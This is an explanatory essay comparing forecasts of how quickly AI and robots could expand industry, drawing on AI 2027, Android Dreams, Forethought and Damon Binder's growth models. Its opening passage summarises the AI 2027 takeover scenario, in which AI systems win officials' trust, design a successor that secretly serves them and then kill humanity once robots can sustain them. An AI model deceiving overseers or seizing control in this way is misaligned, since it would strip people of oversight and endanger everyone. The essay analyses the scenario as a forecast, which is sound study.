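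So the AI can steer a government without robots, but it avoids an open fight until it has them. This distinction makes it easier to accept AI 2027's description of December 2027 as the last chance for humans. People can still physically stop Agent-5 for some time afterwards, but by then the officials who could give the order trust Agent-5's advice.

In AI 2027, the American and Chinese AI systems agree in 2029 to let a joint successor, Consensus-1, replace them both. It is supposed to serve both countries, but it serves the AI systems that designed it. A few people still trade with the robot economy, for example by collecting old equipment for scrap, and everyone knows that humans would lose a war. Consensus-1 delays its attack anyway, because gaining more power makes success more certain. It attacks in mid-2030, once people are getting in the way of its factories and solar panels.

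This order of events satisfies Cotra's condition that AI must be able to maintain itself before it kills everyone. The scenario doesn't show how Consensus-1 checks that it can run chip factories and mines alone, which AI Impacts considers a serious source of risk for any AI in that position. But almost every industry stops needing human workers well before the attack, so Consensus-1 has months to find out where it still depends on them.

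### Why the factories move so fast

AI 2027 models its robot build-up on the Second World War, when governments converted car factories to make planes and tanks. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a million superintelligent AI systems could manage a similar conversion about five times as fast. American factories make about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of the factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain, by then worth $10 trillion, can pay for the factories with less than 1% of its shares.

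The AI also saves time on design and coordination. It needs fewer physical experiments than human engineers because it has excellent simulations and data from the large robot fleets that Tesla and other companies have built by 2027. During the conversion, it can tell every worker which part goes where while phoning every supplier to track deliveries. Kokotajlo and Lifland mention a claim by Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, that Elon Musk built a huge data centre in about a tenth of the normal time. They are sceptical, and write that they would have projected much faster growth if they believed it.

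These are reasons to expect a faster conversion, but the number five doesn't follow from them, and Kokotajlo and Lifland present it as a very uncertain guess. Wartime managers also had working designs for planes and tanks, and workers who knew how to make similar things. In the scenario, a superintelligent designer has to provide the equivalent for robots within months.

After the conversion, growth depends on the robots building more factories. AI 2027 estimates that the special economic zones' economy would double in about a year if they had to supply themselves, and faster if they traded with the rest of the world. The one-year estimate is based partly on a rough calculation that a car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. AI 2027 also suggests that much faster doubling may eventually be possible, since populations of some plants and insects double in weeks.

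Kokotajlo and Lifland write that economic growth in their story speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly 32 times. If the world economy now doubles every 20 years, it would then double every seven to eight months. If robot output started at a million a month at the end of 2028 and doubled every eight months, factories would make about 45 million more robots by mid-2030. Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people, so that many robots might be enough to maintain an AI population of today's size if each could do one person's job. It does not look like enough to fill much of the ocean and then spread across prairies and ice caps, as happens in the ending. That seems to need a far shorter doubling time during 2029, or machines that are each much more productive than a person.

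One objection to the whole build-up is that industrial companies usually grow slowly. SpaceX is older than Facebook, yet Facebook was a household name many years before SpaceX approached a stock-market listing. The scaling assumptions also depend on one another, because new factories need robots, robots need motors and gearboxes, and those need factories and metals of their own. A delay in one place would hold up the others.

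Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's co-authors, discusses a broader version of this objection in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. Sceptics expect a shortage of computing power to slow AI research, and regulations and factory construction times to slow AI's effect on the economy. If both limits are strict, AI has to automate some of the economy, including chip factories, before it can get much smarter, which takes decades. Alexander writes that *AI 2027* disputes the limit on research, because smarter researchers can get more out of the same computers. Superintelligence then arrives while factories are still ordinary, and it can work on the industrial delays with abilities that no human manager has.

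This reply weakens comparisons with SpaceX, whose managers were human and had far less money and government help. But it doesn't apply to delays that management can't shorten, such as the time needed to test a joint for wear or open a mine. The authors think the robots could rely on existing mines at first, and that AI would have found new ones by the time the robot economy outgrew them.

### What the authors have said since

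The authors have revised their dates several times. In a July 2025 note, they pushed their median date for the superhuman coder back by a year and a half. In another note that November, they explained that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence when they published, but that their median dates were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, then moved its dates earlier in its update for the first quarter of 2026. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount.

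None of these milestones requires a robot. An AI company reaches the automated-coder milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give up its AI. The later milestones cover AI research and then all cognitive tasks, so even the scenario's superintelligence could arrive before any robot can do a simple manual task such as changing a light bulb. A change in the forecast for automated coding is therefore evidence about when the industrial part of the scenario might begin, but very weak evidence about how long that part would take.

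In AI 2027, factories reach a million robots a month 21 months after AI becomes a superhuman coder. If an automated coder arrived in mid-2028 and the same interval followed, factories would reach that rate in spring 2030, and the killing of humanity would move from mid-2030 to autumn 2031. The two coding milestones differ slightly, and the authors expect progress to be slower after a later start, so by their own reasoning these dates are too early.

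The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040* (2026), describes what the group thinks governments should do. In it, the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, report that the economy would still roughly double every year and that only 8 per cent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. Five years of such growth would multiply output about 32-fold, whereas unlimited cognitive work at most doubles output in the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.5. The plan therefore appears to rely on machines taking over most physical work too, without superintelligence. This is a bolder claim about robots than the one in *AI 2027*, where superintelligence is the main explanation for the speed.

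### Android Dreams and the shortage of robot data

*Android Dreams* starts from the shortage of training data for robots, which *AI 2027* mostly leaves for superintelligent designers to solve. The essay puts the largest collection of robot movements at less than 0.01 per cent the size of a language model's training data. Robots also can't practise a task billions of times, as AI does with mathematics problems, because each attempt takes too long in the real world.

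In the story, companies get around this one job at a time. Waytek, a fictional American start-up, records people operating robots remotely and trains an AI to imitate them. Once its robots reach 80 per cent of human performance at sorting packages, it rents them out by the hour. It later adds jobs such as folding hotel towels, and by 2030 it has more than 100,000 robots working. Each new job takes months of data collection, and fitting the robots into a customer's operations takes as much time as solving the AI problem.

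Noumena, an invented maker of humanoids, instead trains its robots on video of people at work. Filming a worker takes two to four cameras costing $75 each, while an exoskeleton that records the wearer's movements costs about $5,000. Video lets Noumena automate harder work in manufacturing and farming, but it still has to film each task before its robots can do it. OpenBrain, a name the essay shares with *AI 2027*, eventually works out how to train robots on the huge amount of existing video. This produces "embodied general intelligence", an AI that can control a robot in an unfamiliar place and do most tasks about as well as an average person. In an announcement quoted in *Research Notes*, the author expects embodied general intelligence by 2031 and predicts that robots will outnumber people by 2045.

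This way of learning favors humanoids because a robot can copy a filmed person more easily if its body resembles a person's. Waytek's wheeled machines with simple grippers learn poorly from the same recordings. The essay concludes that humanoids were the fastest route to general robot intelligence. Companies in the story still buy cheap robot arms to pick boxes and fold clothes, so the human shape matters more for learning than for much of the work.

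Robots then help to build robots, but the author doesn't expect this loop to become self-reinforcing until 2035 to 2040. The essay puts actuators at 30 to 50 per cent of a robot's cost, and human labour at about 60 per cent of the work of making actuators. If labour is also 60 per cent of an actuator's cost, eliminating it would make a robot only 18 to 30 per cent cheaper. Larger savings have to come from the rest of the supply chain and from experience. The essay assumes that costs fall by 20 per cent each time production volume doubles. In the story, the cost of a precision gearbox for a robot joint falls from $250 to $100, which at that rate would take just over four doublings, or a 17-fold increase in volume.

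Chinese factories in the story eventually make millions of humanoids a week. To produce eight billion robots between 2035 and 2045, the world's factories would have to average about 15 million a week, even if none wore out.

### Where the extra years come from

The two scenarios give similar dates for when AI will be able to do a person's work at a computer. In *Android Dreams*, researchers remove the last obstacle to human-level "virtual" AI in 2029, about two years after a superhuman coder appears in *AI 2027*. The dates for capable robots are also close, about three years apart. Robots match human dexterity in May 2028 in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, and *Android Dreams* has general-purpose robots by 2031.

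Most of the gap comes afterwards. In the race ending, the robot economy outgrows its zones less than two years after that date, whereas *Android Dreams* puts 14 years between general-purpose robots and half of world GDP. The comparison is rough because it combines dates from two endings, and because a robot economy that fills large parts of the ocean is well beyond half of GDP. But an earlier date for human-level software would close only a few years of the gap.

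The most important assumption is whether human-level AI quickly becomes superintelligent and takes charge of industry. In *AI 2027*, the Agent-5 copies have the equivalent of a century to think during the first half of 2028, and they use part of it to design robots and plan factories. In *Android Dreams*, AI improves without a comparable jump as companies deploy more robots and collect more data, and factories grow through subsidies, competition and falling costs.

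The scenarios also differ in how people respond. In *AI 2027*, displaced workers move to the zones for high pay, and AI systems manage the transition so well that people are happy to be replaced. In *Android Dreams*, workers refuse to be filmed because they know robots will take their jobs, and citizens demand taxes of up to 70 per cent on the profits of companies that automate work. Refusing to be filmed would be a much bigger obstacle for robots that learn each task from video than for a superintelligence that can learn from simulations.

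Each scenario is weak on a question that the other treats in detail. *Android Dreams* does not adequately explain why human-level AI would speed up robotics so little after 2029, even though a company could run thousands of copies of it. A shortage of real-world data could explain this, as Lee and Narayanan would probably argue, but in the essay OpenBrain overcomes much of that shortage by 2031. *AI 2027* does not check whether suppliers could deliver enough parts for its robots. If labour limits the supply of actuators, an AI could relieve the shortage quickly by guiding untrained workers through the job by phone. Such guidance would help much less with a shortage of magnets, and *Android Dreams* puts China's share of magnet production at about 98 per cent.

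## Forethought's three stages of industrial growth

*AI 2027* estimates that a robot economy supplying itself would double in about a year. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reach a similar figure in Forethought's paper on the industrial explosion and explain their reasoning in much more detail. They assume that AI can match top human experts at cognitive work but not surpass them, and that it can do this work in almost unlimited quantity. They then describe three stages: AI first directs human workers, then robots replace those workers in factories that build more robots, and finally molecular-scale machines do the building. They accept that a more capable AI might skip the robot stage.

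### Why factories would lag behind software

Davidson and Hadshar expect the intelligence explosion to start first because AI research involves a narrower range of tasks than physical work, and people leave more records of how they do it. They expect the industrial loop to run more slowly at first, partly because its technology improves more slowly. They estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years, the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less, and robot technology takes one to four years to double. The robot range comes from Goldman Sachs, which had forecast that robot costs would fall by 15 to 20 per cent a year but found that they had recently fallen by 40 per cent a year. The two-year estimate for computation may be too optimistic, since one reading of the same data is that the computation a dollar buys on the best chips has doubled only every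 four to five years since 2008. In that case, the gap between AI and robots comes mostly from algorithms.

Each round of the industrial loop also takes longer, because building a factory usually takes one to two years, while training an AI system takes months. Davidson and Hadshar rely on Benjamin Todd's production estimates for how many years it would take to make millions of humanoids. A slow industrial loop would hold back some research, because robots would build power stations and chip factories that supply AI with energy and computing power.

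### AI-directed human labour

Forethought estimates that physical output could rise about tenfold in the first stage. It multiplies a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run organisations and another doubling from more manual workers to get 12, then rounds down.

The figure for workers comes from studies of how much output varies within a firm. If output follows a normal distribution, a worker three standard deviations above the mean produces 1.6 times the average in one study and 1.9 times in another. About one worker in 740 is that productive, and AI instructions would have to bring the average worker up to roughly this level. That seems plausible when the best workers know a better method, but much less so when they are stronger or have steadier hands. The gain could be larger than Davidson and Hadshar estimate, because their figures describe American workers,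 and less experienced workers in poorer countries may have more to learn.

Forethought estimates the productivity gain from better organisations using research in which a firm two standard deviations above the mean is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as an average one. It stops at two standard deviations because AI without advanced robots could not quickly improve a firm's equipment. But productive firms often employ productive workers, so multiplying the gains from better workers and better organisations probably counts some of the same advantage twice.

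Doubling the manual workforce would require as many office workers to switch as there are manual workers now. Barnett estimates that about 34 per cent of American work can be done remotely, which implies that the manual workforce would grow by only about half even if everyone displaced from remote work switched. In most of the world, manual workers are a larger share of the workforce than in America, so the possible increase is smaller. Some office workers would also rather retire or live on benefits than take manual jobs.

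| Source of the gain | Forethought's estimate | More cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| Better-run organisations | 3 times | 1.7 times |
| More manual workers | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| Combined | 12 times, rounded to about 10 | About 4 times |

Even the cautious total may be too high for some industries. Steelworks and chemical plants typically run day and night already, so better instructions would not raise their output much. Other factories cannot assemble goods faster than materials arrive, though they could use the same steel for more valuable products, such as robots instead of cars. A tenfold rise therefore looks optimistic, but even a fourfold rise would be an enormous change for an economy without better robots.

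### A first doubling in about a year

The world's stock of robots last doubled in six years, by Forethought's count. The next doubling would take about eight years at the growth rate IFR reports for 2025. Davidson and Hadshar think the stock could initially double in about a year once machines can do all the physical work. The machines would copy themselves as a group rather than individually, as in the answer to Lee's regress.

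Their preferred method compares what factories are worth with what they produce:

doubling time ≈ value of physical capital ÷ value added per year

In 2022, American manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment to add $2.6 trillion of value. (The paper gives both figures in billions, but the ratio is the same.) If all that value went into new buildings and equipment, manufacturers would double their stock in about 2.1 years. If they also put each addition to work immediately, doubling would take about 1.4 years, although wear would cancel some of this gain.

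Davidson and Hadshar start from two years and expect better management by AI to cut this by a factor of two to four, to between six months and a year. They don't apply the full sixfold gain from better workers and organisations because new factories are hard to build quickly. Their calculation leaves out the cost of human labour, very roughly half the total, but they expect running factories around the clock to make up for this.

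The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would do work worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to build, it would pay for itself in five months.

Forethought considers the five-month estimate too simple, because the price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. Suppose a factory's owner normally spreads its cost over ten years. If the robot economy has to double in two years, a new factory has to pay for itself in two, so the factory cost per robot is five times as high. Even if the factory accounted for the robot's whole $100,000 price, the cost would rise to $500,000, and the robot would earn $480,000 in two years, nearly enough to cover it. A five-month doubling would also require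 building factories in weeks. These corrections bring the estimate to one to two years. Cheap AI labour might then halve it, because much of the cost of making robots today may be human cognitive work.

This second calculation is weaker, and Davidson and Hadshar give it less weight. It values a robot's work at today's wages, which are high because workers are scarce. A billion robots would compete for the same machines and materials, so each extra robot would be worth much less. The first calculation avoids this problem but leaves out the mines, power stations and roads that supply manufacturers. Damon Binder includes the wider economy by using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* reports that he also gets a doubling time of roughly a year.

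Both of Forethought's calculations assume that the economy reinvests everything it produces. People now consume about 80 per cent of output and reinvest 20 per cent. Forethought has acknowledged that doublings would take five times as long if this continued, so a one-year doubling would take five years, hardly less than the last doubling of the robot stock took. The one-year figure is therefore an estimate of what the machines could do, and people would have to give up a great deal of consumption to reach it. The paper's appendix concludes with a less confident estimate than the main text, an initial doubling time "on the order of a few years".

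### Each doubling shortens the next

If robot technology stayed the same, each doubling would take as long as the last. Davidson and Hadshar expect doublings to get shorter because of Wright's law, an observed pattern in which a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. They assume that when robots become half as costly to make, the robot economy can grow twice as fast. If the first doubling takes *T*, and it takes *k* doublings to halve the cost, then after *n* doublings the next one takes

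*T* × 2^(−*n*/*k*)

If *T* is 12 months and *k* is 3, the first four doublings take 12, 9.5, 7.6 and 6 months. Forethought estimates that *k* is probably between 1 and 5. The table applies its formula to a thousandfold increase, which takes ten doublings.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Time for ten doublings | Length of the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Costs never fall | 10 years | 1 year |
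| 5 | 5.8 years | 3 months |
| 3 | 4.4 years | 5 weeks |
| 1 | 2 years | 9 hours |

The investment firm ARK Invest puts *k* at 1 for robots but does not publish its data, so Davidson and Hadshar turn to other industries. Estimates from studies range from 1 to 2.5 for hardware and from 1 to 10 for chemicals. Their value of 3 for the whole economy comes from a study that measured cumulative research spending instead of units produced, so it applies to robots only if research doubles whenever the robot population does. Davidson and Hadshar find this reasonable because more robots would provide more data and more opportunities to experiment. A value of 3 means costs fall by about 20 per cent per doubling, the same rate that *Android Dreams* assumes.

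Wright's law may not hold for such fast growth. In most industries, cumulative output grew over decades while science and engineering also improved, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall in cost came from production and how much from that wider progress. If the wider progress mattered a lot, robots whose numbers doubled every few weeks would improve much less per doubling than past products did. The formula must also fail eventually, because with *k* at 3 it predicts an infinite number of robots in under five years.

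### Nanotechnology and doubling in days

In the third stage, very small machines would build a wide range of structures. Davidson and Hadshar expect this because small things generally reproduce faster than large ones. One reason is that they have more surface area relative to their mass, so they can take in materials more quickly.

Some bacteria double in hours, but Davidson and Hadshar doubt that anything so simple could rebuild a modern economy, so they look at animals with brains. A fruit fly becomes an adult in seven days and can lay up to 100 eggs a day. In ideal conditions, one pair could become about 200 adults in eight days, doubling roughly every day. Rats take about six weeks to double. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of machines might eventually double in days or weeks.

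The comparison with fruit flies is very speculative. Flies show that something with a brain can copy itself in days, but nobody has shown that a machine can do so and also manufacture a turbine. The paper's authors point out that people have no general way to program a fruit fly. Flies also eat food that other organisms have made, while a machine may have to start from ore. Ready-made food isn't essential for fast growth, since duckweed, a small water plant, doubles in a few days on sunlight, water and dissolved nutrients. But duckweed produces only more duckweed, not other goods. The paper presents doubling in days or weeks as an upper bound on speed. Its authors later conceded that engineers might outdo evolution, or that flies might be too limited to serve as a guide.

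Robots might also run out of room before they became this fast. The authors' appendix tests this in three steps:

1. The first doubling takes about a year, and manufacturers have so far made fewer than 100,000 humanoids.
2. Sunlight delivers about 2 × 10^17 watts to the Earth. If robots used 5 per cent of it and each needed 100 watts, as a human body does, the Earth could support 10^14 of them, a billion times as many as manufacturers have made.
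3. With *k* at 3, every thousandfold increase in production makes doublings ten times faster. A billionfold increase makes them a thousand times faster, so a doubling takes about nine hours.

The calculation gives a few days when *k* is 5 and less than a second when *k* is 1. The second result is physically absurd, which shows how far the calculation extrapolates Wright's law.

The billionfold increase is also misleading, because it applies only to humanoids. Industry has already made vast numbers of motors, buildings and power stations, so it can't repeat the rapid learning that came with the early ones. Forethought mentions this as a caveat. By its figures, world energy use has room to grow about 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If industry as a whole grew by that much with *k* at 3, the doubling time would fall from a year to between two and a half and five weeks. That would still be extraordinarily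 fast, but much slower than the nine hours implied by a billionfold increase.

### Energy, mines and superintelligent engineers

Critics of the paper argue that energy would limit growth well before then. A factory that runs on solar power has to collect enough energy to make the panels for its copy. Today's panels take between one and four years to generate the energy that went into making them, and one study found that a wind turbine in north-eastern Brazil took about half a year. If panels took one year, their number would need at least about eight months to double, even if every new panel immediately helped to make more. The factory also needs energy to make its other machines, and batteries for cloudy weather.

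This is a serious objection to very short doubling times with current solar technology, but it matters less for the first few doublings, when factories could take electricity from existing power stations. Defenders of fast growth answer that duckweed already copies itself on sunlight within days, so physics does not require a payback of a year, and that AI might develop fusion power. *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, a later essay, expresses the minimum payback time in terms of the mass of material needed for each function and the energy needed to produce each kilogram. For example, equipment that took 100 million joules per kilogram to make and generated 10 watts per kilogram would pay back its energy in about four months. A payback of days would require equipment that is far lighter for the power it generates, or materials that take far less energy to produce.

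Mines cause a similar delay, since building one takes years even after geologists have found the ore. Forethought replies that robots could work on many mines at once. But if the economy doubled every year and each mine took three years to build, builders would need about seven mines under construction for every one already open. Forethought guesses that raw materials will not stop growth, because people have always found substitutes or new deposits, but it calls for more research.

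Another objection is that the paper underestimates AI, because a superintelligence would learn more from each robot than human engineers do, which would lower *k*. Forethought responds that learning ten times as much per robot would have the same effect as having already built ten times as many robots. Costs would drop once and then fall at the old rate. If *k* is 3, that drop would make doublings a little more than twice as fast.

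The critic's counterexample is a robot company run by ten-year-olds. However many robots they built, they would probably never catch up with Tesla, because they would eventually be unable to improve the design any further. People once learned to build rope bridges through many failures, but a modern engineer can calculate a design that works the first time. Forethought accepts that human engineers might stop improving robots sooner than a superintelligence would, and that better research methods could bring a very large gain.

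The two views differ little over the first thousandfold increase. Lowering *k* from 3 to 1 cuts the time for ten doublings from 4.4 years to 2, and the paper's single drop has almost the same effect. The views differ much more over the next doubling, which would take about nine hours if *k* were 1 and about 17 days if it were still 3.

### Hanson's earlier estimate

The economist Robin Hanson had already forecast doublings this fast in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, using historical growth rates instead of estimates about factories. The hunter-gatherer population doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming population doubled about every 900 years, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Growth therefore became roughly 250 times faster with farming and 60 times faster again with industry. Hanson writes that another change like these would make the economy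 double every week to month, although dividing 15 years by his factors gives three weeks to three months.

Two changes are very little evidence for a third. Hanson adds two possible earlier changes, involving the growth of the universe and of animal brains, but he calls them very speculative. He also gives economic reasons to expect faster growth. Manufacturers could make machine workers much faster than people can raise and educate children, and the cost of computing falls faster than the economy grows.

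Hanson thinks machines that matched people at most important mental tasks would probably be enough to produce very rapid growth, even if robots could not yet do all the physical work. This is hard to reconcile with Jones and Tonetti's weak-links argument. It also means that his estimate of how fast growth would be, though similar to Forethought's, gives little support to Forethought's account of how robots would produce that growth.

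### Which states might lead

If industry grew this quickly, a country with a modest lead in robots could soon have a large one. Davidson discussed the consequences with his colleague Will MacAskill on Forethought's podcast *ForeCast* in January 2026. According to the episode's introduction, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, they consider why authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage, and whether such a regime could lose the race to AGI but still dominate industry.

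Reinvestment is one way this could happen. Suppose two countries have economies of equal size that would double every year if they reinvested everything. One is a democracy whose citizens consume 80 per cent of output, so it reinvests 20 per cent and its economy doubles every five years. The other is an authoritarian state that reinvests 60 per cent, and its economy doubles every 20 months. If the democracy reaches AGI a year earlier, its economy is only 15 per cent larger when the authoritarian state starts. The authoritarian state catches up about six months later, so being first is worth very little. Five years after it starts, its economy is about three and a half times as large as the democracy's.

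However, an authoritarian government would not necessarily reinvest more, and a democracy could change its policies if it saw a rival pulling ahead. Democracies cut consumption during the Second World War, for example. The example also ignores that the first country to reach AGI could use its lead to design better robots.

Davidson and MacAskill also discuss whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world combined. They suggest that having twice a rival's GDP could be equivalent to a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. An economy growing at 2.3 per cent a year doubles in about 30 years, so the comparison makes some sense if technology advances along with output, as it has in the past. It makes less sense if a country doubles its output mainly by copying factories, because it could then make twice as many missiles as its rival, but they might be no better.

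## Damon Binder's model of a fully automated economy

Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimates in the 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion* that a fully automated economy would double roughly every year. Unlike Forethought's preferred calculation, his estimate includes the suppliers that factories depend on and assumes only production methods that American industry already has.

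### Input-output tables and a two-sector economy

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. His tables show what goes into making each product, such as the ore, electricity and machining needed for a dollar's worth of aluminium. In 1945, as Binder recounts in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure. Military planners then used the method to study how quickly industry could go back to making weapons.

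The Von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate it. For example, suppose an economy has only a machine shop and a steelworks, machines do all the work, and each new machine takes three tonnes of steel. Each machine in the shop can make two new machines a year, and each machine in the steelworks can make four tonnes of steel. One machine in ten wears out every year.

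With 100 machines, the best split is 40 in the shop and 60 in the steelworks. The steelworks then makes 240 tonnes a year, exactly enough for the shop to make 80 machines. Ten of these replace worn-out machines, so the stock grows by 70 a year, and the growth rate is 0.7. If new machines start work at once, the stock doubles in

ln 2 ÷ 0.7 = 0.99 years

The economy grows more slowly if it starts with the wrong mix. If 90 machines were in the steelworks and nobody could move them, the 10 in the shop would make only 20 machines a year. After worn-out machines were replaced, the stock would grow by just 10 per cent at first, while unused steel piled up.

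For an economy with many industries, the same calculation takes the form

(*I* − *A* − *D*)*x* = *gBx*

*x* lists the output of each industry. *A* gives the goods each industry uses up per unit of output, *D* the goods that replace its worn-out equipment, and *B* the stock of buildings and equipment it needs. *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves *x* unchanged. The left side is what remains after production and replacement, and the right side is the new capital needed to grow at rate *g*. The Von Neumann growth rate is the largest *g* that satisfies the equation, and the matching *x* shows how large each industry must be. In the example, *g* is 0.7 and the economy makes three tonnes of steel for every machine.

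### Replacing the workers

Binder applies this equation to 2017 US government tables covering about 400 industries and to records of each industry's buildings, equipment and rates of wear. He replaces every worker with robots and computers but otherwise keeps the methods of 2017. He also assumes that the economy doesn't trade and that, at first, nobody consumes anything.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the cost of a humanoid robot's body at $30,000, since the body needs much the same parts as a car. If the robot works all 8,760 hours of the year and replaces labour costing $30 an hour, it does about $260,000 of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks. Like Forethought's payback estimate, this one relies on today's wages. The growth estimate is more robust because it depends on how many robots each industry needs and what it takes to make them. A robot that wore out beyond repair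 in less than six weeks would never earn back its cost.

Computers do the thinking for every robot and also replace office workers. Binder puts the cost of a server with eight AI chips, including its share of a data centre, at $425,000, and estimates that it can replace about 130 workers. He says the server pays for itself in about a week, but at his figure of $70,000 a year each, 130 workers cost about $9 million a year, which implies two to three weeks. This discrepancy hardly affects growth. The amount of computing needed to match a human brain is a much bigger uncertainty, since plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000.

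The table gives the resulting doubling times in years.

| How intensively factories run | Free labour | Central robot and computing costs | Costs ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Full capacity within existing shifts | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.7 |
| Round the clock, with realistic downtime | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.5 |
| Every hour of the week | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.0 |

When factories run round the clock, robots and computers add only about 0.07 years (less than four weeks) to the doubling time. Making them ten times more expensive adds about 0.7 years. Each robot would then cost $300,000, close to the low hundreds of thousands that Binder gives as the price of a humanoid today. So the annual doubling doesn't depend on robots becoming cheap, as long as they can do the work.

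Robots matter so little because the other capital that workers use is far more expensive. Binder counts about $34 trillion of business buildings, machinery and public infrastructure in the United States, or more than $200,000 for each of roughly 150 million workers. A robot that works day and night replaces about four workers, so a $30,000 robot needs about $900,000 of other capital to work with. In the fastest-growing economy, making robots takes up 1.4 per cent of output and data centres 0.5 per cent, compared with 19.5 per cent for construction and 17.1 per cent for machinery. Machinery is only 1.1 per cent of today's economy.

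Binder then makes the round-the-clock estimate more realistic by including poorer ores, more expensive energy and construction delays, which lengthen the doubling time from 0.88 to 1.2 years. If people also consumed a little under half of the output, the doubling time would be about 2.2 years. Growth would still be fast if slow construction were the only obstacle. If the materials in each new building sat idle for two years on average, the economy would double in about 1.4 years, though such delays have a larger effect when growth is faster.

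Tables for other rich countries give similar results, so the fast growth is less likely to be due to some peculiarity of American industry. But the tables record averages, such as what a typical steelworks needed in 2017, and one scarce type of machine can go unnoticed in the total for a large industry.

### Getting there from today's economy

Today's economy resembles the one with too many machines in the steelworks, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machines for fast growth. Binder first estimates the delay with a simple model in which investors build a separate, fully automated sector:

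d*K*/d*t* = *gK* + *sY*

*K* is the automated sector's capital, which grows at the Von Neumann rate *g* because the sector reinvests everything. *Y* is the output of the ordinary economy, which stays constant, and *s* is the share of it that investors put into the new sector. If the sector starts with nothing, then after *t* years

*K* = (*sY*/*g*) × (e^(*gt*) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the new sector produces as much as the old economy. If it takes *k* dollars of capital to produce a dollar of output a year, this happens when *K* = *kY*. Substituting this into the solution gives the time to the first doubling:

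*T* = (1/*g*) × ln(1 + *gk*/*s*)

About 13 per cent of American GDP goes into new buildings, equipment and housing, which Binder treats as a rough upper limit for *s*. He uses the ratio of capital to output in today's US economy for *k*, and 3 is a reasonable round figure for it. With *g* at 0.6, close to his estimate after construction delays, the first doubling takes

*T* = (1/0.6) × ln(1 + 1.8/0.13) = 4.5 years

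If investors put in only 0.1 per cent of GDP, the same formula gives 12.5 years. These results roughly match Binder's "about five" and "about twelve" years. Cutting investment by a factor of 130 adds only eight years because the new sector soon provides most of its own investment.

The value chosen for *k* probably makes the estimated growth too slow. A sector that grows at 0.6 a year by reinvesting all its net output must produce 60 cents a year from each dollar of capital, so its own *k* would be about 1.7. With that *k*, the first doubling would take 3.6 years at the higher rate of investment.

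Binder's fuller model covers 71 industries and holds consumption at its present level. A planner decides where to invest, and each industry can expand only as fast as other industries supply it. Machinery and metals double within months, because America makes little of either compared with what fast growth requires. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the essential industries, because they are already large and need a lot of capital. Every industry needs energy, so Binder uses utilities as his best single measure of the whole economy.

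| Years until utilities reach | Factories run as now | Factories run round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's output | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.7 | 4.9 |

The second doubling is much quicker than the first because by then the economy makes more of the goods that growth requires. Construction delays averaging a few months lengthen the first doubling from 2.4 to about 4 years, even when factories run round the clock. With realistic saving as well, it takes about 4 to 5 years. For example, if people save half of output and new capital takes six months to come into use, utilities double in 4.3 years and again in another 2.3. Saving more than about 70 per cent of output doesn't speed up growth, because the industries that make machines and building materials cannot expand any faster.

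In the round-the-clock case, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. Whether suppliers could deliver enough parts for them is a separate question. All these dates count from the moment when machines can replace every worker at the assumed cost, and are not a forecast of when that moment will come.

### Energy, metals and chips

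Once robots work, energy limits growth more than metals do. Mining is only about 1 per cent of output. Binder estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines might need two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings, as ores get poorer. This and a smaller increase for iron lower the growth rate by only about 0.02, from 0.79.

Oil would run short much sooner. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, people have already extracted about half of all recoverable oil, and building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the rest. Coal would last far longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. At projected 2030 costs, an economy would double in about 1.4 years if it ran on nuclear power and about 1.5 years if it ran on solar panels with four hours of battery storage. The solar estimate is too optimistic,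 since four hours of storage cannot last through the night.

Binder next asks how much faster growth could be if industry reorganised around robots, using only current or past methods. Companies would no longer need offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments. They could also build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, because a machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment if the economy doubles every year. Old methods might also become attractive again. A 1947 steel mill used many workers and little machinery, which was a disadvantage when wages rose but would be an advantage if cheap robots did the work.

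With these changes, Binder's central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months. This estimate is less reliable than the annual figure. The savings on offices are fairly certain, but his figures for how much companies could cut the cost of each type of equipment are guesses by the AI model Claude, not based on measurements. Binder says the older methods are also hard to compare, since many products have changed greatly since 1947.

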